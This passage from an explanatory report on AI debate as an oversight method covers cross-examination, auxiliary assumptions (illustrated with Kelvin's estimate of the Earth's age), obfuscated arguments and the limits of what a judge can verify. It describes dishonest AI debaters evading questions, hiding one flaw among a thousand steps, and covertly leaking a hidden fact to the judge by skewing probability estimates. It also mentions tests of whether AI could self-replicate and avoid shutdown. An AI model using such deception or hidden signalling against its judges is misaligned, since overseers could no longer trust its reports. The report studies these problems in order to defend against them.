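Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a small version of the prime-counting debate. Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which includes 5 twice. Bob asks a copy exactly what "between" means, and it says greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 is in that range, so Bob can challenge the second count. If the copy had included 5, the second count would have been right, but Bob could have objected that the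 two ranges overlap.

In the dispute about the committee, Bob could ask copies of Alice where the meeting took place before he mentions the door log. If they say it was in the offices, she can't later claim it was in a café. But if Alice has prepared a complete false story, her copies will all tell it, and Bob still needs to find a check that the story fails. Cross-examination can't help with a coin flip that left no trace, because every copy can say "heads".

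### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle. Barnes and colleagues say it takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check.

Suppose Alice misstates the result of a computation that uses more memory than the debaters could write down in the whole debate. Bob wants to halve the computation repeatedly until he reaches a false step. But Alice can give only a vague description of the memory at the halfway point, and exponentially many exact states may fit it. She can then choose a different state to fit each half, depending on which one Bob challenges.

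With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice as she was at the start of the debate for any bit of the memory at any step. If the copies have a usual answer for every bit, these answers describe one complete history of the computation, even if nobody has written it down. Because this history has a false result, at least one of its steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by repeated halving. Alice may then change a bit to make that step look right. But if more than half of her copies give the original value, the chance that none of ten copies contradicts her is less than one in 1,000.

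This assumes that Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making the two debaters copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows. The approach also assumes that the debaters can handle exponentially large computations. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which compares several ways of supervising AI systems, warns that debate can solve a smaller class of problems if we don't assume that the debaters play optimally.

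Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more practical result for computations that the debaters can carry out. As with the trillion-gate circuit, the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. In their version without cross-examination, the judge has to read the computer's whole memory in each round of halving. For a computation with a trillion steps and a million bits of memory, that is about 40 rounds and 40 million bits. With cross-examination, the amount the judge reads does not depend on the size of the memory.

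Cross-examination can also stop Alice from choosing the outcomes of random events in a simulation. She states the probability of each event, and each debater then gives a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The event happens if the result is no greater than the probability Alice stated. If at least one debater picks at random, the result is random, so Alice can't search for the one run in 100 in which it rains. If Bob thinks she has misstated a probability, he can stop the simulation there, and the judge tests that event by sampling it repeatedly. But the judge saves work only if small errors in these probabilities can't add up to a large change in the outcome.

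### Evasion, and a game with no stable strategy

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seems to help in practice, but they give no win rates with and without it. They also expect that some dishonest strategy may defeat it, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

Evasion was already a problem in the earlier debates. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had uneven density, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" density meant and added a new question. A copy under cross-examination can be just as evasive. It might say Bob has framed the question badly and that neither of his options is right. Bob can rephrase the question, and if Alice later relies on a statement that her copy refused to endorse, he can show the judge the refusal. This should work if Alice needs specific claims to make her case, but she might only need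 to delay the debate or confuse the judge enough to force a draw.

Alice may also have no stable strategy. She wants her copies to agree with each other, but she doesn't want Bob to predict what they will agree on. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they can't coordinate in secret. If both members of a team choose at random, they match only a third of the time. If they always choose rock, they match every time, but the other team can choose paper. Barnes and colleagues think that the corresponding debate game has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one side would always want to change its strategy. Training might then cycle through strategies instead of settling on honesty.

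Researchers who want to test cross-examination on people also need a substitute for copying. They could return to an earlier round whenever a debater gives an unexpected answer, and replay the debate with that answer fixed. A losing debater could do this forever, so the method depends on good faith. Alternatively, each debater could have a partner who leaves the room, though Barnes and colleagues had not tested this. If Alice seems to have changed her meaning, her partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Bob's partner then reads the whole debate, and Bob's team wins if his partner correctly guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. A commenter noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always demand this test.

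### When honest copies disagree

Copies of an honest debater may also give different answers. Another commenter worries that a dishonest debater could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that honest people would often disagree on the answer. The commenter's example is a harder version of the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

The rules make this worse by letting the questioner choose which answer to show. Suppose that an honest debater's copies each have a 5% chance of giving an unusual answer to some question. If the dishonest debater asks ten copies, the chance of getting at least one unusual answer is

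1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With five such questions it rises to about 92%. The judge would see an honest debater appear to contradict themselves, without seeing the many copies that agreed. Showing the judge all the answers would reveal how rare the contradiction was, but would take more of the judge's time.

The judge also has to decide whether a difference between two copies' answers matters. One commenter gives the example of copies that answer "dog" and "canine", which usually isn't a contradiction. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but they make some kinds of evasion harder to catch, and a debater could tell every copy to answer "yes".

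Researchers have not yet combined cross-examination with some newer forms of debate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open problem for prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments. Debaters in that protocol can no longer answer each other with counterarguments, so researchers would also have to find a way to restore those.

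## When the auxiliary assumption is wrong

If the door log has no entries for the committee's members, cross-examination can stop Alice from changing her story to say they met in a café. But she can also keep her story that they met in the committee's offices and claim that the card reader was broken that day.

Logically, she is entitled to say this. The judge expected to find the entries by relying on both her claim that the committee met and the auxiliary assumption that the door recorded everyone who came in. The missing entries show that these can't both be true, but either of them still might be. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Predicting the result of an experiment takes several assumptions, including some about how the instruments work, and a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is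 wrong, but not which.

### Dividing the blame

The judge can't decide by logic alone which of the two to give up, but starting probabilities help. In the door-log example, the judge started out 50% confident that the committee met and 80% confident that the door recorded everyone. The missing entries lower the first probability to 12.5% and the second to 70%.

If the judge had seen the invitations and started out 90% confident that the meeting took place, the same missing entries would lower that probability to 56% and the probability that the door recorded everyone to 35%. The judge would then attribute the missing entries mostly to the door failing to record people.

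Dishonest debaters can exploit this on either side of a dispute. If the committee never met, Alice can defend her false claim by blaming a card reader that worked perfectly. If the committee did meet, but a caretaker had propped the door open for a delivery, then Bob is the dishonest debater and can use the empty log against Alice's true claim. These two debates look the same to the judge, because in both the entries are missing, Bob says the log is reliable, and Alice says it isn't.

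The judge should ask how likely the excuse was before anyone opened the log, because accepting every excuse makes it impossible to refute anything, while rejecting them all will sometimes mean ruling against an honest debater. Suppose the reader records everybody on days when it works and nobody on days when it doesn't. If it fails one day in 100, missing entries have a probability of 1% if the committee met and about 70% if it didn't, so the judge should divide the odds on Alice's claim by about 70. If it fails every other day, the judge should divide them by only 1.7.

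An excuse also has its own consequences. A broken card reader would have missed everyone, so if the log shows 40 other people arriving on 3 March, Alice has to say that the reader failed only for the committee's cards, which is a much rarer fault.

### Discounting the evidence

Sometimes nobody can find out whether the assumption holds. Suppose the judge learns that the log's calendar may have been wrong, so that the page headed "3 March" covers some other day. The judge thinks the members' entries would appear on that other day's page with a probability of 0.6, whichever debater is right. If the calendar was correct, the probabilities are still 0.9 if the committee met and 0.3 if it didn't. For a judge who is 50% confident in the calendar, the likelihood ratio after finding the entries is

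(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.75 / 0.45 ≈ 1.67.

With a reliable calendar it was 3. The table gives the effect of other levels of confidence.

| Confidence in the calendar | Finding the entries multiplies Alice's odds by | Missing entries divide them by |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 7 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Doubt about the auxiliary assumption weakens strong evidence the most. Suppose a check would favour one side by 1,000 to 1 if its assumption holds, because the result is certain if that side is right and has a probability of 0.001 if the other side is right. If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and the result then has a probability of 0.6 whichever side is right, the ratio falls to about 16 to 1. More precise measurements would hardly help, since reducing the 0.001 to zero would still leave the ratio at 16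 to 1.

### Taking the Earth's temperature

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a famous estimate of the Earth's age that went wrong in this way, although his arithmetic was correct. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), he calculated how long ago the Earth solidified from how quickly rock gets hotter with depth. Measurements varied from place to place, but a commonly accepted average was one degree Fahrenheit per 50 feet, or about 36.5°C per kilometre.

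Kelvin assumed that the Earth started as a solid ball, about 3,900 degrees Celsius hotter than its surface is now. The surface cooled almost at once, and since then the heat inside has escaped only by conduction, spreading through the rock as it does through the handle of a pan. As the cooled outer layer gets thicker, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. After a time t, the gradient near the surface is

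G = T / √(πκt),

where T is the initial temperature difference and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Solving for t gives

t = T² / (πκG²).

With T = 3,900 K, κ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s and G = 0.0365 K/m, this comes to about 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 96 million years. Kelvin's figure was 98 million.

Kelvin was careful about the inputs to his calculation of the Earth's age. Nobody knew much about how great heat changes the properties of rock, so he allowed for any age between 20 and 400 million years. Better measurements would not have corrected his estimate. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007), repeating his calculation with the best modern values still gives between 24 and 96 million years, while the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

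Suppose Alice and Bob debate the Earth's age in 1862. Alice says it is 4.5 billion years, and Bob says it is at most 400 million. The judge can't check either age, but Bob can use Kelvin's formula to derive a consequence of Alice's claim. If she is right, the temperature should rise by only about 5.3°C per kilometre of depth. The judge takes a thermometer down a mine and finds a gradient about seven times as steep. Even the gentlest gradient Kelvin cited, about 16.6°C per kilometre, is about three times as steep as predicted, so Alice loses the debate although her claim is correct.

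A second calculation seemed to support Bob's side. Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years, assuming that its energy came from gravity, the only plausible source then known. American Scientist's article says that this agreement must have made him more confident about the Earth. But the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about then. The two estimates agreed although they were wrong for different reasons.

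### Perry looks at the assumptions

John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, found the mistake about the Earth in 1894. He tried to convince Kelvin privately, failed, and wrote to *Nature* in 1895. He said it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", and suggested examining the assumptions instead.

Perry questioned the assumption that heat moves no more easily deep inside the Earth than near the surface. If the interior can flow, even very slowly, hot material rises and replaces the heat that the outer layer loses. The cooled layer then stops thickening, and the gradient stays steep for much longer.

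A rough version of the calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a solid lid 50 kilometres thick covers a well-stirred interior. The gradient in the lid is the temperature difference across it divided by its thickness, so a gradient of 36.5°C per kilometre means that the interior is now 1,825 degrees hotter than the surface. If R is the Earth's radius and L is the thickness of the lid, the time the interior takes to cool from 3,900 degrees to 1,825 is

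t = (RL / 3κ) × ln(3,900 / 1,825) ≈ 2.1 billion years.

Changing one assumption made the estimated age of the Earth more than 20 times as high, with the same rock and thermometer readings. According to American Scientist, Perry's own calculation allowed any age up to two or three billion years. Computer models of the Earth's interior have since confirmed his reasoning.

Even after scientists learned that Kelvin's answer was wrong, most blamed the wrong assumption. In 1903, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radioactive decay releases heat, and Ernest Rutherford soon argued that this overturned Kelvin's estimate. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth had no unknown source of heat, but adding radioactivity to his calculation barely changes the result. In 100 million years, conduction brings heat to the surface from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, which is about 5% of the volume of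 the mantle (the thick layer of rock below the crust). Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also says that the main error was to ignore every way for heat to escape except conduction. The radioactivity explanation was still common more than a century later, so learning that a conclusion is false may do little to show which assumption is to blame.

### What a judge could have known

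If a judge in 1862 had asked why anyone should believe that the Earth's interior is solid, Kelvin could have given two reasons. *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* cites experiments in which melted granite and other rocks shrank by about 20% as they froze. A crust forming on a molten Earth would therefore be denser than the liquid below it, and would break up and sink until the planet was more or less solid. Kelvin had also concluded that the Earth as a whole was more rigid than a glass ball of the same size, and probably more rigid than a steel one.

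Part of the evidence for this rigidity came from tides, which pull on the Earth for hours at a time. Something can be rigid for hours and still flow over millions of years. Kelvin liked to demonstrate such a material. He floated corks on water, covered them with a layer of shoemaker's wax and put bullets on top. Nothing seemed to happen at first, but after a year the bullets had sunk through the wax and the corks had risen through it. Perry alluded to this wax in his argument with Kelvin, and pointed out that passages in mines gradually close up.

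A judge could have checked both the wax and the mines. They show that the evidence from tides doesn't rule out a flowing mantle, though neither proves that it flows. So by 1895, a judge had good reason to be much less confident in Kelvin's assumption. Suppose that if heat moves only by conduction, a gradient as steep as the measured one has a probability of 0.5 for a young Earth and 0.005 for an old one. Suppose also that if the interior flows, the probability is 0.3 for either. A judge who is certain that heat moves only by conduction should then take the gradient to favour a young Earth by 100 to 1, while a judge who is 50% confident of this should put the ratio at only about 2.6 to 1.

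The judge could also have asked the geologists, most of whom thought the Earth was much older than Kelvin did. But they could not explain what was wrong with his argument. In 1867, Kelvin asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay whether geological history might have lasted ten billion years. Ramsay said yes, and added that he could not understand the physicists' reasons for a limit. That figure is more than twice the true age, and American Scientist's article says other geologists' estimates were often further from the truth than Kelvin's. The geologists' disagreement was some evidence that one of Kelvin's assumptions was false, but it was hard to know how much weight to give it. I think the best verdict available in 1895 was that the gradient could not settle the question.

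### Arguing about the assumption instead

Supporters of debate can reply that if Bob's refutation depends on an assumption, Alice can dispute the assumption, and the debaters can look for a check that settles that dispute. This often works. For example, if Alice says the card reader was broken, Bob can point to the 40 other people in the log.

But that check has assumptions too, such as that the 40 entries are genuine. Alice can dispute those next, and so on with every new check. The process ends well only if the debaters reach a statement that the judge can check directly or already has good reason to accept. Otherwise they run out of time or ideas, and the judge has to discount the evidence by however much doubt remains.

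Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* prints a reply in which Kelvin says that there was no ground for assuming that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock, an assumption he took to be the main basis of Perry's argument. But Perry had suggested several ways for heat to move faster inside the Earth, and his conclusion needed only one of them. A judge who decided the whole dispute on the conductivity of hot rock could have ruled for Kelvin without considering whether the interior flows.

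Some disputes may never reach common ground. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argues that "wrong beliefs come in sets", so people use one wrong belief to explain away evidence against another. Another commenter replies that the other side could say the same. This is less of a problem in debate than in politics, because debaters only have to convince the judge, not each other. But if the judge holds one of these sets of beliefs, the honest debater may have nothing to appeal to.

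Honest debaters also need to be able to admit that an assumption is uncertain. Suppose an assumption has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. If the assumption is true, the dishonest debater gains only ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.02 points, but if it is false, the honest debater gains ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 5.3. On average, the honest debater finishes about 0.09 points ahead.

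### Two pipes and a perpetual motion machine

An honest debater can be sure that an argument contains a false assumption and still be unable to find it. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem with a physics puzzle about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. Beth Barnes played both debaters, so neither side knew anything that the other didn't.

She believed that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any good argument for the other answer would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy. But she could also see how to argue for the other answer without mentioning friction:

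1. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, as long as its height doesn't change.
2. The principle applies when no energy is lost.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. Applying the principle here suggests that the pressure is higher in one of the pipes.
5. So water from that pipe should squirt further.

As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault. She was in the same position as the geologists who doubted Kelvin's conclusion but couldn't find an error in his physics.

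The honest debater did have a good consequence to point to. If the dishonest answer were right in the frictionless case, perpetual motion would be possible, and most judges would accept that it isn't. A judge who didn't accept this would be harder to convince, because the debaters can't test every machine that anyone might build. The honest debater would have to teach that judge why energy is conserved.

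The debate rules at least let an honest debater state Duhem's point precisely. Suppose Alice's argument needs two claims, X and Y, and Bob knows that they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If he gives each a probability of 50%, the judge may multiply the two and conclude that Alice has a 25% chance of being right about both. Barnes and Christiano therefore have debaters give each claim's probability assuming the earlier claims are true. Bob can then say that X has a 50% chance of being true, and that if X is true, Y has a 0% chance. This accurately reports what he knows, but the judge still needs a reason to believe it.

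### Hiding one flaw among a thousand

Barnes could not find the flaw in an argument with five steps. Obfuscated arguments, the long arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, make this much harder. Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement X that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts:

- X.
- If X, then F.

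Together these entail F. Because F is false, exactly one of them is false, but someone who doesn't know whether X is true can't tell which. Alice then picks another uncertain statement, Y, and defends X with two more:

- If Y, then X.
- If "if Y, then X" is true, then X.

These entail X, and if X is false, exactly one of them is false. Which one depends on whether Y is true. She defends "if X, then F" in the same way with a third statement, Z. She now has four assertions, and exactly one is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding it.

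This is the hardest form of Duhem's problem. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he knows that the group contains a mistake. But Alice has used more than 1,000 statements, each equally likely to be wrong, so he can truthfully say of each one that it is almost certainly correct.

The halving method can fail for the same reason, as Barnes and colleagues show with a counting example. In the hospital dispute, suppose Bob knows that the true total was 3,000 patients, but not the daily figures. Alice claims 3,008 by adding one patient on each of eight days. Bob can keep halving the year, but he has to guess which half to challenge, so his chance of ending on one of the eight days is about 8/365, or 2%. If he guesses wrong, the judge can check the register for that day and find Alice's figure correct.

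Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust only those arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were false. Such an argument has to be either short enough to search or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could make its conclusion false. Kelvin's argument was short. According to American Scientist, it added only three assumptions to the conservation of energy: that the Earth is rigid, that its properties are the same throughout, and that there is no undiscovered source of energy. A judge could have gone through them in an afternoon, but 33 years passed before Perry published his objection.

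As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) summarise in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prover-estimator debate guarantees that an honest debater can win against obfuscated arguments with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent uses. The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the conclusion. If one false step among 1,024 can overturn an argument, the argument is far from stable.

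### Should judges weigh whole arguments?

The judge in the Bernoulli debate might have done well just by comparing the two sides. The perpetual-motion argument is short and convincing, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that it might have won that way. But they wanted the judge to decide one very small claim instead, because they thought this was more likely to keep working on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

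Kelvin's example supports their caution. His argument was short, it used well-tested physics, and he was one of the most respected scientists of his time. A judge who compared it as a whole with the geologists' vaguer case would probably have chosen the wrong side. Each line of his arithmetic was correct, so examining small claims would not have helped either, unless somebody had thought to challenge the right one.

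A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested, as a compromise, that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is the suspicious kind. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend if they come only from experience. Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their arguments in full, so that each can quote the other's unsupported statements. This works only when the arguments are short enough to write out.

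A judge who hears two plausible arguments for opposite conclusions learns that at least one contains a mistake. That is a good reason to be less confident in the assumptions of both, even if neither debater can say which assumption is false.

### True evidence that points somewhere else

So far, the danger has been a wrong verdict. Holland and colleagues (September 2026) study how a debater can influence the judge's other beliefs even when the verdict is right. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many pieces of evidence would show that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater chooses the ones that also suggest poor maintenance.

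This could matter in a later debate about who should pay for repairs. The judge may already accept that the owners neglected the bridge, and a debater can use that as an auxiliary assumption even though nobody has argued for it or had a chance to refute it.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for the debate protocol in which Alice states the probability of each random step in a computation. Debaters estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. Alice can use this tolerance to send a message by raising every estimate slightly if some hidden fact is true and lowering them if it is false. Small enough shifts hardly affect her chance of winning, but they make some outcomes slightly more common, and information about the fact builds up as the debate goes on.

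The leak is slow. Under the paper's assumptions, the shifts guaranteed to be safe for Alice are smaller than 1/2,400. If each step is about equally likely to go either way, somebody counting the outcomes would need about 2.4 million steps to guess the hidden fact correctly 90% of the time. The theorem also measures only how much information the transcript contains, and doesn't establish that a human judge would notice the pattern or be misled by it.

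Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over many recent steps, as well as the error in a single step. Honest errors tend to cancel out in the average, but deliberate shifts in one direction don't. With a suitable threshold, a debater who reports honest estimates for a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts estimates enough for the test to detect wins less than 1% of the time.

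This doesn't help in the bridge case, where every statement may be accurate and the debater's bias is in the choice of evidence. An opponent could point out that a design fault might have caused the same cracks. But the debate is about whether the bridge is safe, so an opponent who only wants to win gains nothing by correcting the judge's impression of why it is unsafe.

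## When nothing within the judge's reach depends on the answer

Better checks and better assumptions can help the judge only if some available check has a possible result that is more likely if Alice is right than if Bob is. Sometimes no such check exists. Suppose Alice says that the committee discussed a merger over lunch, and Bob says it talked only about football. Both debaters were listening through a speakerphone, so they know who is right, but neither kept a recording. The committee's members have since died, and none left a note about the lunch.

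### Two worlds and one transcript

In one possible world the committee discussed the merger, and in another it talked only about football. Every check the judge can make has the same result in both. Adding either debater's claim to what the judge accepts is a conservative extension in the sense defined earlier.

Alice is honest in the merger world and lying in the football world, and the reverse is true of Bob. Suppose that each of them, when lying, says exactly what they would have said if their claim were true. The judge's position is then hopeless:

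1. Alice argues in the same way in both worlds, and so does Bob.
2. Any check the judge makes has the same result in both worlds.
3. So the judge reads the same transcript in both worlds. If the debaters make some choices at random, each possible transcript has the same probability in both.
4. If the judge rules for Alice with probability a in one world, the judge also does so in the other. The verdict is right with probability a in the merger world and 1 − a in the football world.
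5. The average is (a + 1 − a)/2 = 1/2.

A liar might do even better with some other strategy, so one half is the most the judge can count on. A longer debate or cross-examination doesn't help, because a lying Alice in the football world could add anything an honest Alice could add in the merger world.

The limit applies to the average over both worlds, so a judge who always rules for Alice can still be right every time in the merger world. If the judge has good reason to think committees discuss business at 90% of their lunches, ruling for Alice will be right 90% of the time, but the judge would have been right just as often without a debate.

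### When the transcripts differ slightly

Usually the two worlds differ slightly. Suppose the judge can read the company's phone bill, and there is a 60% chance that it shows a call to the company's lawyers that afternoon if the committee discussed the merger, and a 40% chance if it didn't.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions, written δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here the event is a call to the lawyers, and δ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, let S be the set of transcripts that lead the judge to rule for Alice, and let P₁(S) and P₂(S) be its probabilities in the merger world and the football world. The judge's average accuracy is

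½P₁(S) + ½(1 − P₂(S)) = ½ + ½(P₁(S) − P₂(S)) ≤ (1 + δ)/2.

With δ = 0.2, the judge can be right at most 60% of the time on average. The judge achieves this by ruling for Alice exactly when the bill shows a call. The door log in the earlier dispute was much better evidence, with δ = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the judge could be right 80% of the time.

Weak checks are more reliable together if they are independent. A judge who sided with the majority of about 40 such checks, each as weak as the phone bill, would be right about 90% of the time.

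### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that the judge's checks give the same results whether or not the claim is true, and that a liar can imitate an honest debater. The first condition can hold without the second. Suppose the debaters dispute whether a dying accountant told them both the code to a safe. The safe opens with the same code either way, so dialling any particular number gives the same result. But if the accountant did tell them, Alice can tell the judge which number to dial, and if not, she can only guess.

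It also assumes that debaters show no involuntary signs of lying. Suppose liars hesitate in 30% of debates and honest debaters in 10%. The probability that only Bob hesitates is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 when he is lying and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 when Alice is. This gives δ = 0.2 again, so a judge with nothing to check could still be right 60% of the time. Relying on this would be unwise with AI systems, because training them to win debates also trains them not to hesitate.

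Finally, the proof assumes that a debater will lie if lying wins. If Alice would tell the truth anyway, her statement is evidence, but the judge needs some reason from outside the debate to believe she is honest.

Chiesa and colleagues use a similar comparison to show that some claims can't be verified without revealing a secret. A company says it has designed a molecule that passes every one of a laboratory's tests, but it won't disclose the structure. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random, pretend it passed, and otherwise send exactly the messages an honest company would. A prospective partner who never asks the laboratory about that molecule can't tell the two companies apart, and asking requires the structure. The proof treats test results as independent random bits, which real test results are not, but it also covers debates in which only the honest debater knows the secret.

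### Why the checks run out

Judges can find themselves in this position for several reasons, and what they can do about it depends on the reason.

- **No trace exists.** The lunch is an example, as is the untraceable coin flip that Irving and colleagues describe. No amount of money or patience helps.
- **The trace costs too much or comes too late.** A claim that a bridge will stand for 80 years has an obvious test, but the judge has to rule this week. Another judge, with a larger budget or a later deadline, might have no difficulty.
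- **The evidence is longer than the debate.** The judge could check any part of it, but not enough of it to reach the answer.
- **The expert can't explain the answer.** An experienced debater may recognise the truth without knowing any argument for it.
- **The liar chose the lie to fit the checks.** The truth left traces, but the liar foresaw the checks and picked a story that passes them all, as Alice did with the café.

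### Ten envelopes each

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* uses a simplified game called feature debate to study debates too short to present all the relevant evidence. A world is a long list of numbers, called features, and the answer to the question can be calculated from them. Each debater reveals N features. They can't successfully lie about a feature because the judge can check any one of them. The judge then estimates the answer, and the debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins.

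For example, suppose 11 committee members vote by secret ballot in sealed envelopes, and the question is whether the number of "yes" votes was odd. Each debater can open ten envelopes. Alice, who is honest, opens ten ballots, and Bob opens ten envelopes of unrelated mail. The judge now knows all but one of the votes but still gives each answer a 50% chance, because the last vote determines whether the count is odd. If each debater could open 11 envelopes, Alice could settle the question alone.

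More generally, if the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the honest debater wins. If it depends on N + 1 features, the error can average one half and, in the worst case, reach the maximum of 1.

The worst cases happen when the judge is confident for a bad reason. Suppose there are 100 ballots and the judge expects only one in 10,000 to be a "yes", but every member voted "yes". After each ballot is opened, the judge is about 99% sure that no "yes" votes remain, so each new ballot reverses a confident verdict. Whoever speaks last wins, by opening either another ballot to reverse the verdict or a piece of unrelated mail to leave it unchanged.

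The paper suggests detecting this, without knowing the truth, by checking whether changing the order of speakers changes who wins. If the order makes a large difference, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. But a small difference is not reassuring, since the order makes no difference in the dispute over 11 ballots.

Short debates can also go wrong when the evidence consists of independent pieces that simply add up. Suppose Alice, who is honest, has 50 weak pieces of evidence that each favour her by 1.5 to 1. Bob has five misleading pieces that each favour him by 4 to 1. If each debater presents five, the judge should favour Bob by

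4⁵ / 1.5⁵ ≈ 135 to 1,

although the evidence as a whole favours Alice by about 620,000 to 1. She would need 18 turns to overtake him. Bob can make this worse by raising problems that have innocent explanations, because she has to spend her turns explaining them.

Some questions are easy to debate even when there is a great deal of evidence. In the paper's example, each feature can change the answer by at most half as much as the one before. Even if each turn reveals only one binary digit of one feature, 25 turns per debater are enough to keep the error to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A debate about a hospital's total spending might resemble this if a few large bills account for most of it, but a debate about whether the hospital made an odd number of payments would not, because every payment affects the answer equally.

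### What the slinky does

One question in the OpenAI researchers' physics debates was about the surprising behaviour of a slinky, a toy coiled spring. Videos show what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. The researchers decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect or require debate to work when a debater can only say that the evidence shows its answer is right.

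That was a reasonable choice for people who wanted to study arguments. But a video is an excellent check, so a judge who can watch it can settle the dispute. The difficult case is when the judge can't observe a slinky and has to rely on a debater who has seen many.

The judge could test the debater on similar questions instead. For example, a radiologist who can't explain why a scan looks cancerous might correctly diagnose 190 out of 200 old scans whose outcomes are known. This is good evidence of skill, but a skilled debater could answer the test questions honestly and then lie about the disputed scan.

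Alignment researchers call a broader version of this problem "inaccessible information". Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. A patient's next words are accessible because someone can wait and hear them, whereas the patient's thoughts may not be. A model might need to represent those thoughts to predict the words well, but its training only rewards it for getting the words right.

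This definition allows for answers that are true even though nobody can verify them at the time. A model trained to predict the next day's events might predict the next month's just as well. The proof about two worlds doesn't rule this out, because it concerns debaters who will lie to win. But a model that honestly reports what it knows and a model that says whatever would survive checking can give the same answers to every checkable question. Their developers would then need some other way to tell which one they had trained.

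### Eight weeks of looking for a test

Sincere people can also fail to find a test that would settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to find one, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting events. The 11 concerned participants were all experts.

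They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100 as much as possible. In this report's terms, they were looking for discriminating consequences that they could check within seven years.

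The sceptics' median forecast began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall was partly due to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

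One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

A question can be worth this little in advance even if one of its answers would change somebody's mind a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and would drop to 6.2% if some event happened. But the participant gives the event only a 20% chance, and would rise to just 29.7% if it didn't happen.

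Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A judge could eventually test that difference, but not by 2030.

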